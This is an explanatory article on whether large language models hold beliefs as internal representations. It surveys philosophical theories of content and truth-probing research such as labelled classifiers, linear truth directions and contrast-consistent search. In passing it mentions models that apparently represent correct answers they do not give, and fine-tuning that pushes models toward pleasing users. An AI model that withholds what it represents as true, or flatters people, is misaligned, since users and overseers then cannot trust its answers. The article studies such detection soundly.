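# Belief as internal representation in language models

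## What the account claims and why it looks inside the model

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case. Most beliefs are ordinary, such as that the mug is on the desk or that Paris is in France, and people keep only a few of them in mind at once. Philosophers have long disagreed about what it takes to have a belief, and they now disagree about whether large language models have them. These models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They write sentences that read like statements of belief, and some of those sentences are false. Asking whether a model was mistaken or had the means to know better amounts to asking what it believes, if it believes anything.

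Representationalism is the view that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that has that content and plays the role of a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023), most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept the bulk of this view. In a person, the internal state would be something in the brain, and in a language model it would be some pattern in the numbers that the program stores or computes. Researchers can therefore investigate whether a model has beliefs, at least in part, by examining those numbers.

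### A state, a content and a role

Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, two of the view's best-known advocates, reached it from different starting points, and Fodor's was human thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives a formula that follows Fodor: a subject S believes that P if and only if there is a mental representation #P# such that S bears a certain relation R to #P#, and #P# means that P. Hoping, fearing and desiring have formulas of the same form, each with its own R. Someone who hopes that Paris will be sunny and someone who believes that it will be have representations with the same meaning, but their minds use them differently. A representation that serves as a belief is available for relevant inferences and for working out how to get what one wants. Philosophers sometimes say, metaphorically, that such a representation is in the "belief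 box". Fodor also held that these representations are sentences in an inner language, but the formula doesn't require this.

Dretske's approach also covers much simpler creatures. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them downward, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. For Dretske, the magnet represents the direction of safe water because its function is to indicate that direction. But he holds that the bacterium has no beliefs, because belief requires an integrated set of such indicators, acquired partly through associative learning and available to guide the organism's behaviour. He regarded how rich the set must be as a question of terminology.

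Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the common core of these views to language models. On this account, a system believes that p only if some state inside it represents p and plays the causal role of a belief. First, the model must have an internal state that one can identify. Second, that state must have content that is true or false depending on how the world is. Theories differ over whether content comes from carrying information, causal links, shared structure or a history of selection. Third, the state must contribute to the model's later computation in the way a belief would.

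A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose researchers find a pattern that appears whenever a model processes "Paris is in France". If the pattern marks only that the text names a capital city, it has the wrong content. If it does mean that Paris is in France but doesn't affect anything the model writes, it has the right content but lacks the required role. A pattern can also have the wrong kind of role. A model writing a novel in which Paris belongs to Italy may well represent Paris as Italian and use that representation in every chapter, but as a supposition of the story rather than a belief.

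Dispositionalists and interpretationists locate belief in patterns of behaviour. On their view, an alien who practised tax law and followed football as competently as anyone would have beliefs about both, whatever was going on in its head. A representationalist would treat the alien's behaviour as evidence of these beliefs, but would stop attributing them if it turned out that nothing inside the alien represented tax law or football.

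### From a sentence to an activation

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. To process the statement "Paris is in France", the model first splits it into tokens, units of text that may be whole words or fragments. This example treats each word as one token. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. At this stage the vector for "France" contains information about that word and its position, but not about the words before it.

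The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each vector separately. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. The activation for token *i* at layer *m* depends only on the activations for tokens 1 to *i* at layer *m* − 1. So the activation for "Paris" is identical in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". Only the activations for the last token can depend on the whole statement.

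Researchers who look for a judgement of truth inside a model usually look at the activation for the statement's final word. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reason that if a model computes and stores a judgement of whether a statement is true, this activation will contain it. They also prefer late layers because they assume a model must process grammar and word meaning before it can assess truth. In a 60-layer model from Meta, they read layers 52, 56 and 60. Their statements ended in a full stop, and it made little difference whether they used the activation for the full stop or for the word before it.

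The model uses the last layer's activation for the last token to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "Paris is in", a good model gives "France" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write text, the program picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

The model's weights, billions of parameters set by training, determine how one layer's activations are turned into the next layer's. In the main phase of training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in some existing text. A further phase, fine-tuning, adjusts them towards answers that people rate highly. After that the weights stay fixed, and the model computes new activations for each text. The weights therefore hold whatever the model has retained about Paris from its training, while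 its representation of a particular sentence about Paris is in the activations. Goldstein and Levinstein propose that the activations are what can be true or false.

This research often uses two tools. The first is a probe, a small classifier, separate from the model, that takes an activation as its only input and estimates some property, such as whether a statement the model read was true. The simplest probe computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the activation and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the vector *w* and the number *b* to examples. The vector *w* defines a direction in the space of activations. If the probe works, activations for true statements lie towards one end of that direction and activations for false ones lie towards the other.

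Steering means changing an activation along a chosen direction, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, and letting the remaining layers run. In Goldstein and Levinstein's grammatical example, a model should assign "apples" a higher probability than "apple" after "I ate these". If researchers edit the activation for "these" from plural to singular and the probability of "apple" rises relative to "apples", they have causal evidence that the model uses what they edited. To run the same experiment on "Paris is in France", they would push the activation towards the false end of the direction and check whether the model then continues as though the statement were false.

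### Why measure belief from the inside

People ordinarily find out what others believe without looking inside their heads. Decision theorists have long reconstructed a person's beliefs and desires from her preferences, and economists have practical methods that use money to elicit beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) review these methods and find that they break down on language models.

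The simplest way to find out which of two claims someone thinks is likelier is to let her choose between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. A scoring rule can also show how confident she is. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who announces probability *x* for a claim receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If her real confidence is 0.7, she expects to earn 79 cents on average by announcing 0.7, 75 cents by announcing 0.5, and 70 cents by announcing 1. In general, with confidence *c*, her expected payment changes with *x* at the rate 2(*c* − *x*), so she expects to earn the most by announcing her real confidence.

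A language model cannot collect the money, and there is little reason to think it would want it. The promise of payment is more text in the prompt. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the model can base its response on anything the prompt includes or leaves out, so clever wording cannot rule out the prompt's influence on the answer. Asking the model directly what it believes is no better. Models produce falsehoods fluently, and a model can answer a question about its beliefs without consulting any internal record of them, simply by producing the sort of answer its training has made likely.

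People's actions give some evidence of their beliefs beyond what they say. Someone who keeps buying into the stock market presumably believes it will rise, whatever she says. Herrmann and Levinstein saw little comparable evidence in language models, which they described as having no bodies, doing no long-term planning and only outputting probabilities over tokens.

Anyone who has a model's weights can read every activation, alter any component to see how the output changes, then reset the model and start again from an identical state. Psychologists can't do this with human subjects. But the weights and activations are unlabeled numbers, so reading them doesn't by itself reveal what they represent. Levinstein and Herrmann adapt an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, that bushes trimmed into identical elephants may have quite different branches underneath. Likewise, a model that writes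 like a person need not resemble one inside.

This argument is about evidence and does not depend on representationalism. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that on many accounts belief needs no internal representation of truth, and that people long explained one another by beliefs and desires with hardly any access to brains. An interpretationist could accept their advice to look inside the model and still deny that belief consists in what is found there.

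One of its premises is also out of date. Both papers were about text-only models, but by 2026 developers were building what they call agents, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe as modular systems that combine a language model with external tools and databases. When an agent is asked to get someone to Paris and consults the French railway timetable instead of the Japanese one, its action is more like buying shares than making a remark. Even for text-only models, Goldstein and Levinstein thought the premise too strong, since a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs. They cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. A version of ChatGPT made more generous proposals after playing the responder.

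*AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds it hard to resist the conclusion that language agents have beliefs and desires by Fodor's own criteria, partly because designers build the agents' natural-language representations to work as beliefs and desires do in common-sense psychology. But those representations are sentences that the agent reads and writes. Even if they give the whole agent a belief, that doesn't settle whether any activation in the underlying model is a belief.

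Behavioural evidence is no longer as thin as it was, but it remains hard to interpret. A small change of wording can change what a model does, which makes it difficult to credit the model with one settled view. Goldstein and Levinstein consider two ways round this difficulty: each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a stable system may say different things to please different users. Transcripts alone will often fit both. The case for looking inside the model now rests more on this ambiguity than on a shortage of behavioural evidence, and also on how easily those who have the weights can do it.

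### Can a next-token predictor track truth?

Some critics think the search for beliefs inside a language model is futile. In 2021, Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together linguistic forms according to statistics about how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that belief in the full sense requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood, which a bare language model lacks because it "just models what words are likely to follow from what other words". He held that the mechanisms it uses for this cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether the words are true. He allowed that a model contains knowledge, but only in the way an encyclopedia does, where it would be a figure of speech to say that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda.

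Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the argument invalidly infers how a system achieves its goal from what that goal is. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make money. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth in some domains along the way. Similarly, a model trained only to predict well might learn to distinguish true statements from false ones because doing so helps it predict. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that it is easier to continue a physics textbook with some grasp of physics.

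Millière and Buckner call the critics' inference the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It overlooks fine-tuning, which optimises models for more than prediction, and it treats a system's training objective as a full description of what the system does. The first objection has little force against Shanahan, who specifically discussed the "bare-bones" model. The second does apply to him, because knowing that a mechanism exists to predict words doesn't tell us what it is sensitive to. He needs an argument for his "cannot" and does not supply one.

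The reply shows that a language model could track truth, and that doing so would often help it predict text, but not that any given model does so. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves cite work in philosophy and evolutionary theory on when accurate beliefs bring no advantage, and on when an organism does better not to form beliefs at all. They conclude that whether models track truth is largely an empirical question. Features of text prediction could point either way. Training rewards a model for predicting the word the author wrote, and authors repeat errors, write fiction and flatter their readers. For a great deal of text, a model that tracked what people commonly say about a subject would predict as well as one that tracked the facts. Fine-tuning on human ratings also pushes models towards what people like to hear. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that models represent the world but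 remain undecided about whether they have beliefs, and they still call the data inconclusive in the version of their paper published in July 2026.

Levinstein and Herrmann also concede that they have not fully answered their critics. Bender and colleagues and Shanahan doubt that language models contain any model of the world, and the investor example does not address that doubt. A predictor can use quantities that it never observes. Someone forecasting coin tosses may estimate the coin's bias and base each forecast on that estimate, though she sees only heads and tails. Levinstein and Herrmann think it would be fairly surprising if language models used no such hidden variables. But a hidden variable that helps to predict sentences about Paris might represent the city or only the habits of people who write about it, and its usefulness for prediction does not show which.

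## What gives an internal state its content

Suppose a probe finds a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers call this a truth direction, but a position along it could represent that a statement is true, that people are likely to write it, or that reliable sources assert it.

For most statements about Paris, these properties go together. But "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false, even though people often repeat it. Truth differs less often from what reliable sources assert, but until 1956 biology textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes, when the real number is 46. A model trained only on text from before 1956 might have an activation for "Humans have 48 chromosomes" that lies firmly at the true end of the direction. The model would be mistaken if the direction represents truth, but right if it represents what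 reliable sources assert.

The activation is the same on both readings, so something else must determine its content. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) look for it in natural relations between internal states and the world. These relations must not already involve meaning, or the explanation would be circular. The main theories of content differ over which relations determine content.

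### Information, causes and error

Dretske's account of content starts from information, such as the information smoke carries about fire. On his definition, a state carries the information that *p* if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of *p* is 1. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) uses a looser measure, mutual information: *I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z*|*R*). Here *H*(*z*) is the uncertainty about some feature *z*, and *H*(*z*|*R*) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the state *R*.

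Suppose half the statements in a set are true, and a statement's position on the direction matches its truth 90 per cent of the time, with errors equally common on both sides. Knowing the position reduces the uncertainty about truth from 1 bit to 0.47, so the direction carries 0.53 bits of information about truth. Now suppose half the statements are ones people commonly write, and the positions match this property 95 per cent of the time. The direction then carries 0.71 bits about what people commonly write, and a theory of content needs a rule for selecting one of the two properties. If the rule selected the property with the larger figure, the content would be whichever property the state matches most often, and many of the model's apparent errors would count as correct representations of something else.

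Fodor called a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a horse seen in poor light that triggers the brain state dogs usually trigger. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the viewer has made no mistake. Likewise, if the Great Wall myth pushes a model's activation to the true end, the content becomes "true or widely repeated", and the model is not wrong about the wall. On this account a state can never be wrong, but a state must be capable of being wrong to count as a representation.

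Dretske explained error by fixing a state's content as the information it carries at the end of a learning period. A child who learned to recognise dogs by seeing dogs can then mistake a horse for one. This works badly for a language model because its training data included myths alongside facts. There may never have been a period in which only true statements produced the activations associated with truth.

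Fodor's own remedy is to check which link depends on the other. A mule painted with stripes can make someone think of zebras, but only because zebras do so, and zebras would still do so if painted mules didn't. By the same test, "true" is the content if falsehoods reach the true end only because truths do. If people had always and consistently written that Paris is in Italy, a model trained on their text would presumably put that statement at the true end, which suggests that the link to truth depends on the link to what people write.

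But the same argument could also imply that people think about reflected light rather than zebras. People detect zebras by the light that zebras reflect, and they would respond the same way to anything else that reflected light in the same pattern. As Landau and Keren note, the reflected light and the image on the retina both lie on the causal path to the brain, and a causal theory has to explain why neither of them is the content. Text plays roughly the same role for a language model as reflected light does for an eye. Anyone who thinks that people's thoughts are about zebras and not light needs a reason to favour the more distant cause, and that reason might apply to the model too.

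### Structure and inferential role

According to structural theories, internal states get their content partly because the relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances in a city. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, in which a linear probe recovered the locations of places from the model's activations at the last token of each place name. The recovered locations closely matched real geography, although the model had learned from text alone.

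The problem with explaining content by correspondence is that correspondences are too easy to find. An arrangement of points that mirrors the distances between cities may also mirror how often those cities appear together in text. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not settle what a state refers to, since several networks of properties can share one structure. Millière and Buckner add that a correspondence gives a state content only if the system exploits it, so that the system's success at a task depends on the match.

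A truth direction has some structure, though less than a map. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, and a conjunction is true only when both parts are. If activations follow these rules, that counts against the view that they represent what people are likely to write or what reliable sources assert. People are unlikely to write "The Seine contains an even number of fish" or its negation, and reliable sources assert neither, yet one of the two is true. But the rules can't distinguish truth from truth according to some consistent picture of the world. A biology textbook from 1950 can follow both rules and still wrongly give humans 48 chromosomes.

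According to conceptual role theories, an internal state gets its content from its role in inference. On this view, "and" gets its meaning from the conclusions people draw from sentences that contain it, and other concepts get theirs from larger networks of inferences. Piantadosi and Hill, whose argument Millière and Buckner discuss, hold that language models can learn such roles from text. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" has meaning even though no such machine exists. By this standard, a direction represents truth if the model treats it as truth in its inferences. For instance, a model that puts "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe" at the true end of that direction should also put "Paris is in Europe" there.

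The classic difficulty is holism. If a state's content depends on its whole network of inferences, any change to the network changes the content. Each training step adjusts many weights, so hardly any two stages of training would share a content. Researchers could not then say that a model had rejected a claim about chromosomes it once believed, because after the change it could no longer represent that claim.

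A defender of the view that inferences determine content can count only a small core of inferences, such as the logical ones, but a consistent textbook that is wrong about the world also conforms to those. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of representations are internally coherent, and that, barring a miraculous coincidence, only some connection with the world could explain why a system has a network that fits it.

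### Function and history

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain a state's content by its function, in theories known as teleosemantics. A state represents what it has the function of responding to or indicating. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping. Teleosemantics treats misrepresentation similarly, since a state can fail to perform its function and still have it.

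Neander uses the example of a toad, whose perceptual states respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured toads with these states because they caught more flies. She concludes that the states represent small, dark, moving objects, so a toad that snaps at a dark pellet rolled past it has perceived the pellet correctly. If content instead depends on what the toad needs from the state, the content might be "food", and the toad has then misperceived the pellet. Explaining content by function allows for error, but it doesn't settle whether a state represents the cue a creature detects or the benefit it gains.

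The best-known objection to classical teleosemantics comes from Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate walks and talks as the man does, but natural selection never shaped his brain, so on this theory his thoughts about Paris have no content. A similar case for language models would be a random number generator that happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model. Every activation, probe reading and answer would be the same, but on a strict historical theory none of them would have content. An ordinary copy of a trained model's weights avoids this problem, because the original's training determined their values.

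Historical theories imply that Swampman, a physical duplicate of a person, formed by chance, has no beliefs when he first appears because he has no history. Some philosophers think this refutes the theories, and others accept this implication. If Swampman does lack beliefs for this reason, researchers with complete access to a model's weights and activations would still need to know how it was trained to establish what its states represent.

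*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantic explanations of content assume an already organised system in which something downstream uses the state. A probe does not count as this user because researchers add it after training. If no part of the model used the truth direction, training could not have favoured it because of what it indicates.

### Can gradient descent do the work of natural selection?

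Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training provides the kind of history that teleosemantics requires. Weight settings that reduce prediction error tend to persist, much as traits that increase fitness do, and they identify a setting's function with its role in reducing the error. They note that mutations are random, while the training algorithm, gradient descent, changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error. They consider this difference irrelevant to teleosemantics because both processes establish what counts as normal performance.

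For each batch of text, the training algorithm computes the loss *L*, which measures how badly the model predicted the batch. It then replaces the weights *w* with *w* − η∇*L*, where ∇*L* gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases and η is a small step size. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on that batch by η‖∇*L*‖². The weights therefore change as they do because the change improves prediction. Teleosemantics requires an explanation of this form, in which a state exists because of its effects.

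Gradient descent differs from natural selection in two ways that deserve more attention than the randomness of mutation. First, natural selection works on a population, while gradient descent adjusts one set of weights, which makes it more like learning within a single animal. This need not be a problem, because Coelho Mollo and Millière count both selection and learning as sources of function. Second, natural selection preserves a trait because of what it did in earlier generations, while a gradient step makes a change because of what it would do on the current batch. This second difference shrinks over a long training run, because a change lasts only if later batches don't reverse it.

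Training also produces by-products. Hearts pump blood and make a sound, but natural selection did not favour them for the sound. A truth direction could be a by-product too, and researchers can look for evidence of a kind that biologists cannot get about a toad's ancestors. If *a* is an activation's position along the direction, ∂*L*/∂*a* measures how the loss on a given passage would respond to a small change in that position. Developers who keep copies of the weights from different stages of training can compute this derivative for each passage at each of those stages.

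Records of how an internal state contributed to prediction during training could help decide whether the state represents a statement as true or as likely to be written. The objective of pretraining, the main phase of training, can't decide this alone, because a system's goal doesn't show how the system achieves it. The informative passages are those whose writers get things wrong, because there a false statement can be the likely one.

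When the model reads text by someone who believes the Great Wall myth, it might keep the claim at the false end of the direction and predict the next words by combining that position with a separate estimate of what the author believes. The direction would then have contributed to prediction by tracking truth, or something very close to it. Alternatively, the claim might move towards the true end whenever the surrounding text suggests a credulous author, in which case the direction would have contributed by tracking what the author is likely to write.

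Neither result would show whether the state represents truth or reliable assertion. To distinguish the two, researchers would need training text in which the sources are wrong and other evidence reveals the truth, such as laboratory records that conflict with the textbooks. If no such text influenced the model, its training history favours neither content over the other.

Nicholas Shea's theory brings several of these ideas together. It requires that the system can exploit a relation, either a correlation or a structural correspondence, and that it has a function stabilised by evolution, learning or design. A state gets its content from the relation that explains how the system succeeds at that function. Landau and Keren report that, on this view, Swampman's states have no settled content when he first appears but can acquire it as he learns from feedback. The randomly generated model's states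 could presumably acquire content too, if someone trained it further.

Yetman thinks Shea ties representation too closely to success. A traveller who lines up the compass backwards on a map of Toronto will reliably get lost, but she still has a map. Yetman therefore requires only that the information enable robust behaviour related to the feature, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. The objection has less force where training defines success. If developers trained a model to give false answers, it might use a truth direction to avoid true ones. That would count as success by the standard of its training, so Shea's theory could still give the direction the content "true".

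### Words or the world

The internal states of a system trained only on text may seem unable to have content of that kind. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared the problem facing symbolic AI programs to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each unfamiliar string of symbols is defined only by more strings. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face the same problem with vectors instead of symbols, which they call the vector grounding problem.

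They distinguish several kinds of grounding. Words can be linked to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a database, or to a common understanding between speakers. These links all connect representations with other representations, so they leave open how a representation connects with the thing it is about. Only referential grounding makes that connection. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that this is the relevant notion but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

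Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to show why cameras and microphones would not be enough. In it, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes, and a neural network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. Its representation of a football would be closely linked to the sight of a pitch, the sound of a ball and the movement of a kick. Yet the network never interacts with a football and only receives data that people produced by interacting with footballs, as does a model trained on text. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree.

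Goldstein and Levinstein answer the worry about text in two main ways. First, cats cause people to write about cats, and this writing shapes the model, so cats are among the causes of the model's activations. Second, a state doesn't have to be caused by what it represents. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm, but the storm doesn't cause the reading, since a drop in air pressure causes both.

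They also suggest that a capable system could form hypotheses about what produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences generated by processes with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode probabilities for those hidden states, arranged in the geometric pattern that theory predicted. This is good evidence that models trained to predict sequences can track variables they never observe. But those probabilities also determine what the process is likely to produce next, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the activations represent the hidden states or forecast the sequence.

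Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy important conditions from every major theory of what gives an internal state its content. Some of their evidence comes from a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes recovered the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and editing those activations changed the moves it predicted. They take the first result as evidence that the activations carry information about the board, and the second as evidence that the activations influence the model's output. They cite studies of colour and direction terms as evidence that a model's internal states share the structure of what they represent, and the training process as evidence that those states have a representational function. They add that these conditions come in degrees, and that language models meet them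 more fully than a robot vacuum cleaner does.

This case is weaker because much of the evidence comes from different systems, and the theories may assign different contents to the same state. For example, a truth direction could carry information about truth, respond correctly to negation and affect the model's output even if its function is to track what people write.

Millière and Buckner set out the most serious objection to the claim about function, which Patrick Butlin raised in 2021. Training a model to predict the next token favours states that track facts about language, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, but it does not seem to give internal states the function of carrying information about anything beyond language. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world helps prediction. That may be true, but they still have to show that training favoured a particular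 state because it tracks the world. They also note that many current models process images, but the same objection applies to a model that learns only to predict which picture goes with which caption.

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the missing function in later training, when reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. People judge answers partly by whether they are accurate, so this training can favour internal states because they help the model get facts right. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some models achieve referential grounding in limited domains without this training.

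Raters, however, can reward only what they believe is accurate. In 1950 they would have approved the wrong answer that humans have 48 chromosomes, so the truth direction might instead represent what raters find acceptable. The same problem arises for people. A schoolchild who gave that answer in 1950 won her teacher's approval, but she still had a false belief about chromosomes, not a true one about her teacher. A state can therefore be about the world even when the feedback that shaped it was imperfect. But the child also interacted a lot with the world outside school, which helps explain why her thoughts were about more than her teachers' opinions.

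Developers also use rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. A program can check whether the model's code passes a set of tests or whether its arithmetic is correct. These rewards provide the clearest case that a state has the function of tracking truth, though only about code and calculation. For a question like where Paris is, the program normally checks the model's answer against one taken from something people wrote.

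A single direction could acquire different functions at different stages of training, much as feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped birds to fly. Suppose that reinforcement learning barely changes the weights that produce the direction but trains later layers to rely on it for accurate answers. If a state's content depends on how the state originally arose, the content would stay the same, but if it depends on current use, it could change from "likely to be written" to "true". A probe fitted before reinforcement learning might still work just as well afterwards, in which case its accuracy would not reveal the change.

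## How truth probes are built and where they fail

Researchers usually find a truth direction by training a probe, so the result depends on the examples and the training objective. Most probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. The best-known alternative uses no labels and relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Either kind of probe can score well by detecting something other than truth. In 2023, a simple test with the word "not" showed that some probes did this.

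### Learning from labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, also thought keeping track of truth helps a model predict text. For example, a passage that says the sun orbits the Earth often goes on to call this an old misconception. They trained a classifier to look for a record of truth in the model's activations.

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For five topics, they wrote the statements from tables. For example, they used the row for hydrogen to write "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made a false statement by taking the number from another row at random. For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, then dropped 48 that at least one of two human checkers questioned.

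Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran each statement through a model, recorded the activation for its last word at a chosen layer, and trained a small neural network to predict from that activation whether the statement was true. The network has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Unlike a linear probe, it can draw a curved boundary between true and false statements, so it doesn't yield a single truth direction.

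A classifier trained and tested on statements about cities might learn a pattern that holds only for cities. Azaria and Mitchell therefore trained theirs on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it averaged 71 per cent accuracy on OPT-6.7b, a model from Meta, and 83 per cent on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Guessing would give 50 per cent. When they showed OPT a few labelled examples and then asked it which statements were true, its accuracy was 54 per cent.

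The classifier was not simply measuring how likely a sentence was. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a higher probability than "The world is round and rotates" (about 5 in 10 million against about 3 in 100 billion), but the classifier scored the first 0.03 and the second 0.62. Its accuracy was lower on 245 statements that OPT had generated, between 56 and 64 per cent depending on the layer. It rated about 70 per cent of these statements as true, while human judges accepted 49 per cent. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that it may have rated anything that sounded plausible as true.

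Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, build a linear probe from the average activation for true statements, μ⁺, and the average for false statements, μ⁻. The truth direction is the difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. To assess a new statement, they subtract the overall average from its activation to get *x* and compute σ(θ·*x*). Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for equally many false ones. Then θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is (2, 1). For a new statement at (2.5, 4), *x* is (0.5, 3), θ·*x* is 1, and the probe outputs 0.73. The second number doesn't affect the output because its average is the same for true and false statements.

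Linear probes are more often fitted with logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates true examples from false ones. Marks and Tegmark point out that this may not be the direction along which the model represents truth. If the model represents another feature, such as topic, along a direction that partly overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts the probe to reduce the interference. Subtracting the averages avoids the tilt as long as the other feature varies independently of truth, because its effect then cancels out.

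In "The Geometry of Truth", Marks and Tegmark tested truth probes on Llama 2 models of three sizes. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. This is hard to explain unless the model's activations for the two kinds of statement share something more general than subject matter or phrasing.

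Marks and Tegmark also tested more thoroughly whether their probes were detecting likely text. Llama 2 assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", so false negated statements about cities tend to be more likely text than true ones (*r* = −0.63). A probe trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements of this kind from false ones. The truth probes were therefore detecting more than probability.

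### Searching for consistency without labels

People can label only the statements they can check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which works without labels and is meant to apply even to statements people can't check. CCS looks for a direction in the model's activations along which a statement and its negation always get opposite values.

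CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model reads both, and the researchers record an activation for each. The activations may differ because one answer is right and the other wrong, but they also differ because the texts end in different words. To remove the effect of the wording, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for the "No" activations. A linear probe then converts the results into two numbers, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, meant to be the probabilities that "Yes" and "No" are correct.

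Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²

confidence loss = (min{*p*⁺, *p*⁻})²

The consistency loss is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the confidence loss penalises any pair in which neither number is close to 0. A probe that always output 0 would have a confidence loss of 0 but a consistency loss of 1. The table gives both losses for four pairs of outputs.

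| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.968 | 0.035 | 0.000009 | 0.001225 | 0.001234 |

If a model is 60 per cent confident that the answer is "Yes", a probe that reports 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.4 for "No" has a CCS loss 1,600 times as large as one that reports 0.99 and 0.01. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that CCS can at best reveal what a model believes outright, not how confident it is. Scoring rules that reward reporting actual confidence, like the Brier score, require knowing which statements are true, and CCS was designed to work without that information. *Polarity-Aware Probing*, a 2025 paper that trains with the CCS losses, nevertheless describes the result as "continuous representations of factual beliefs".

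To answer a question, CCS averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and classifies the answer as "Yes" if the result is above 0.5. But the losses don't determine which end of the direction corresponds to true. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy under both readings and kept the higher score, so a CCS probe can't score below 50 per cent.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, which included film reviews and general knowledge questions. Its accuracy averaged 71 per cent across five models, compared with 67 per cent for the models' own answers and 84 per cent for a probe trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80 to 71 per cent, while CCS stayed above 80. The model therefore seems to have represented some correct answers that it did not give. Its answers may have got worse because the prompt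 was unusual, rather than because it was imitating mistakes, since Burns and colleagues report that correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

### What happened with "not"

In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, along with CCS, for Meta's LLaMA 30B. Their version of the classifier was 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts after training on the other topics. They then negated some of the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On these statements, accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing.

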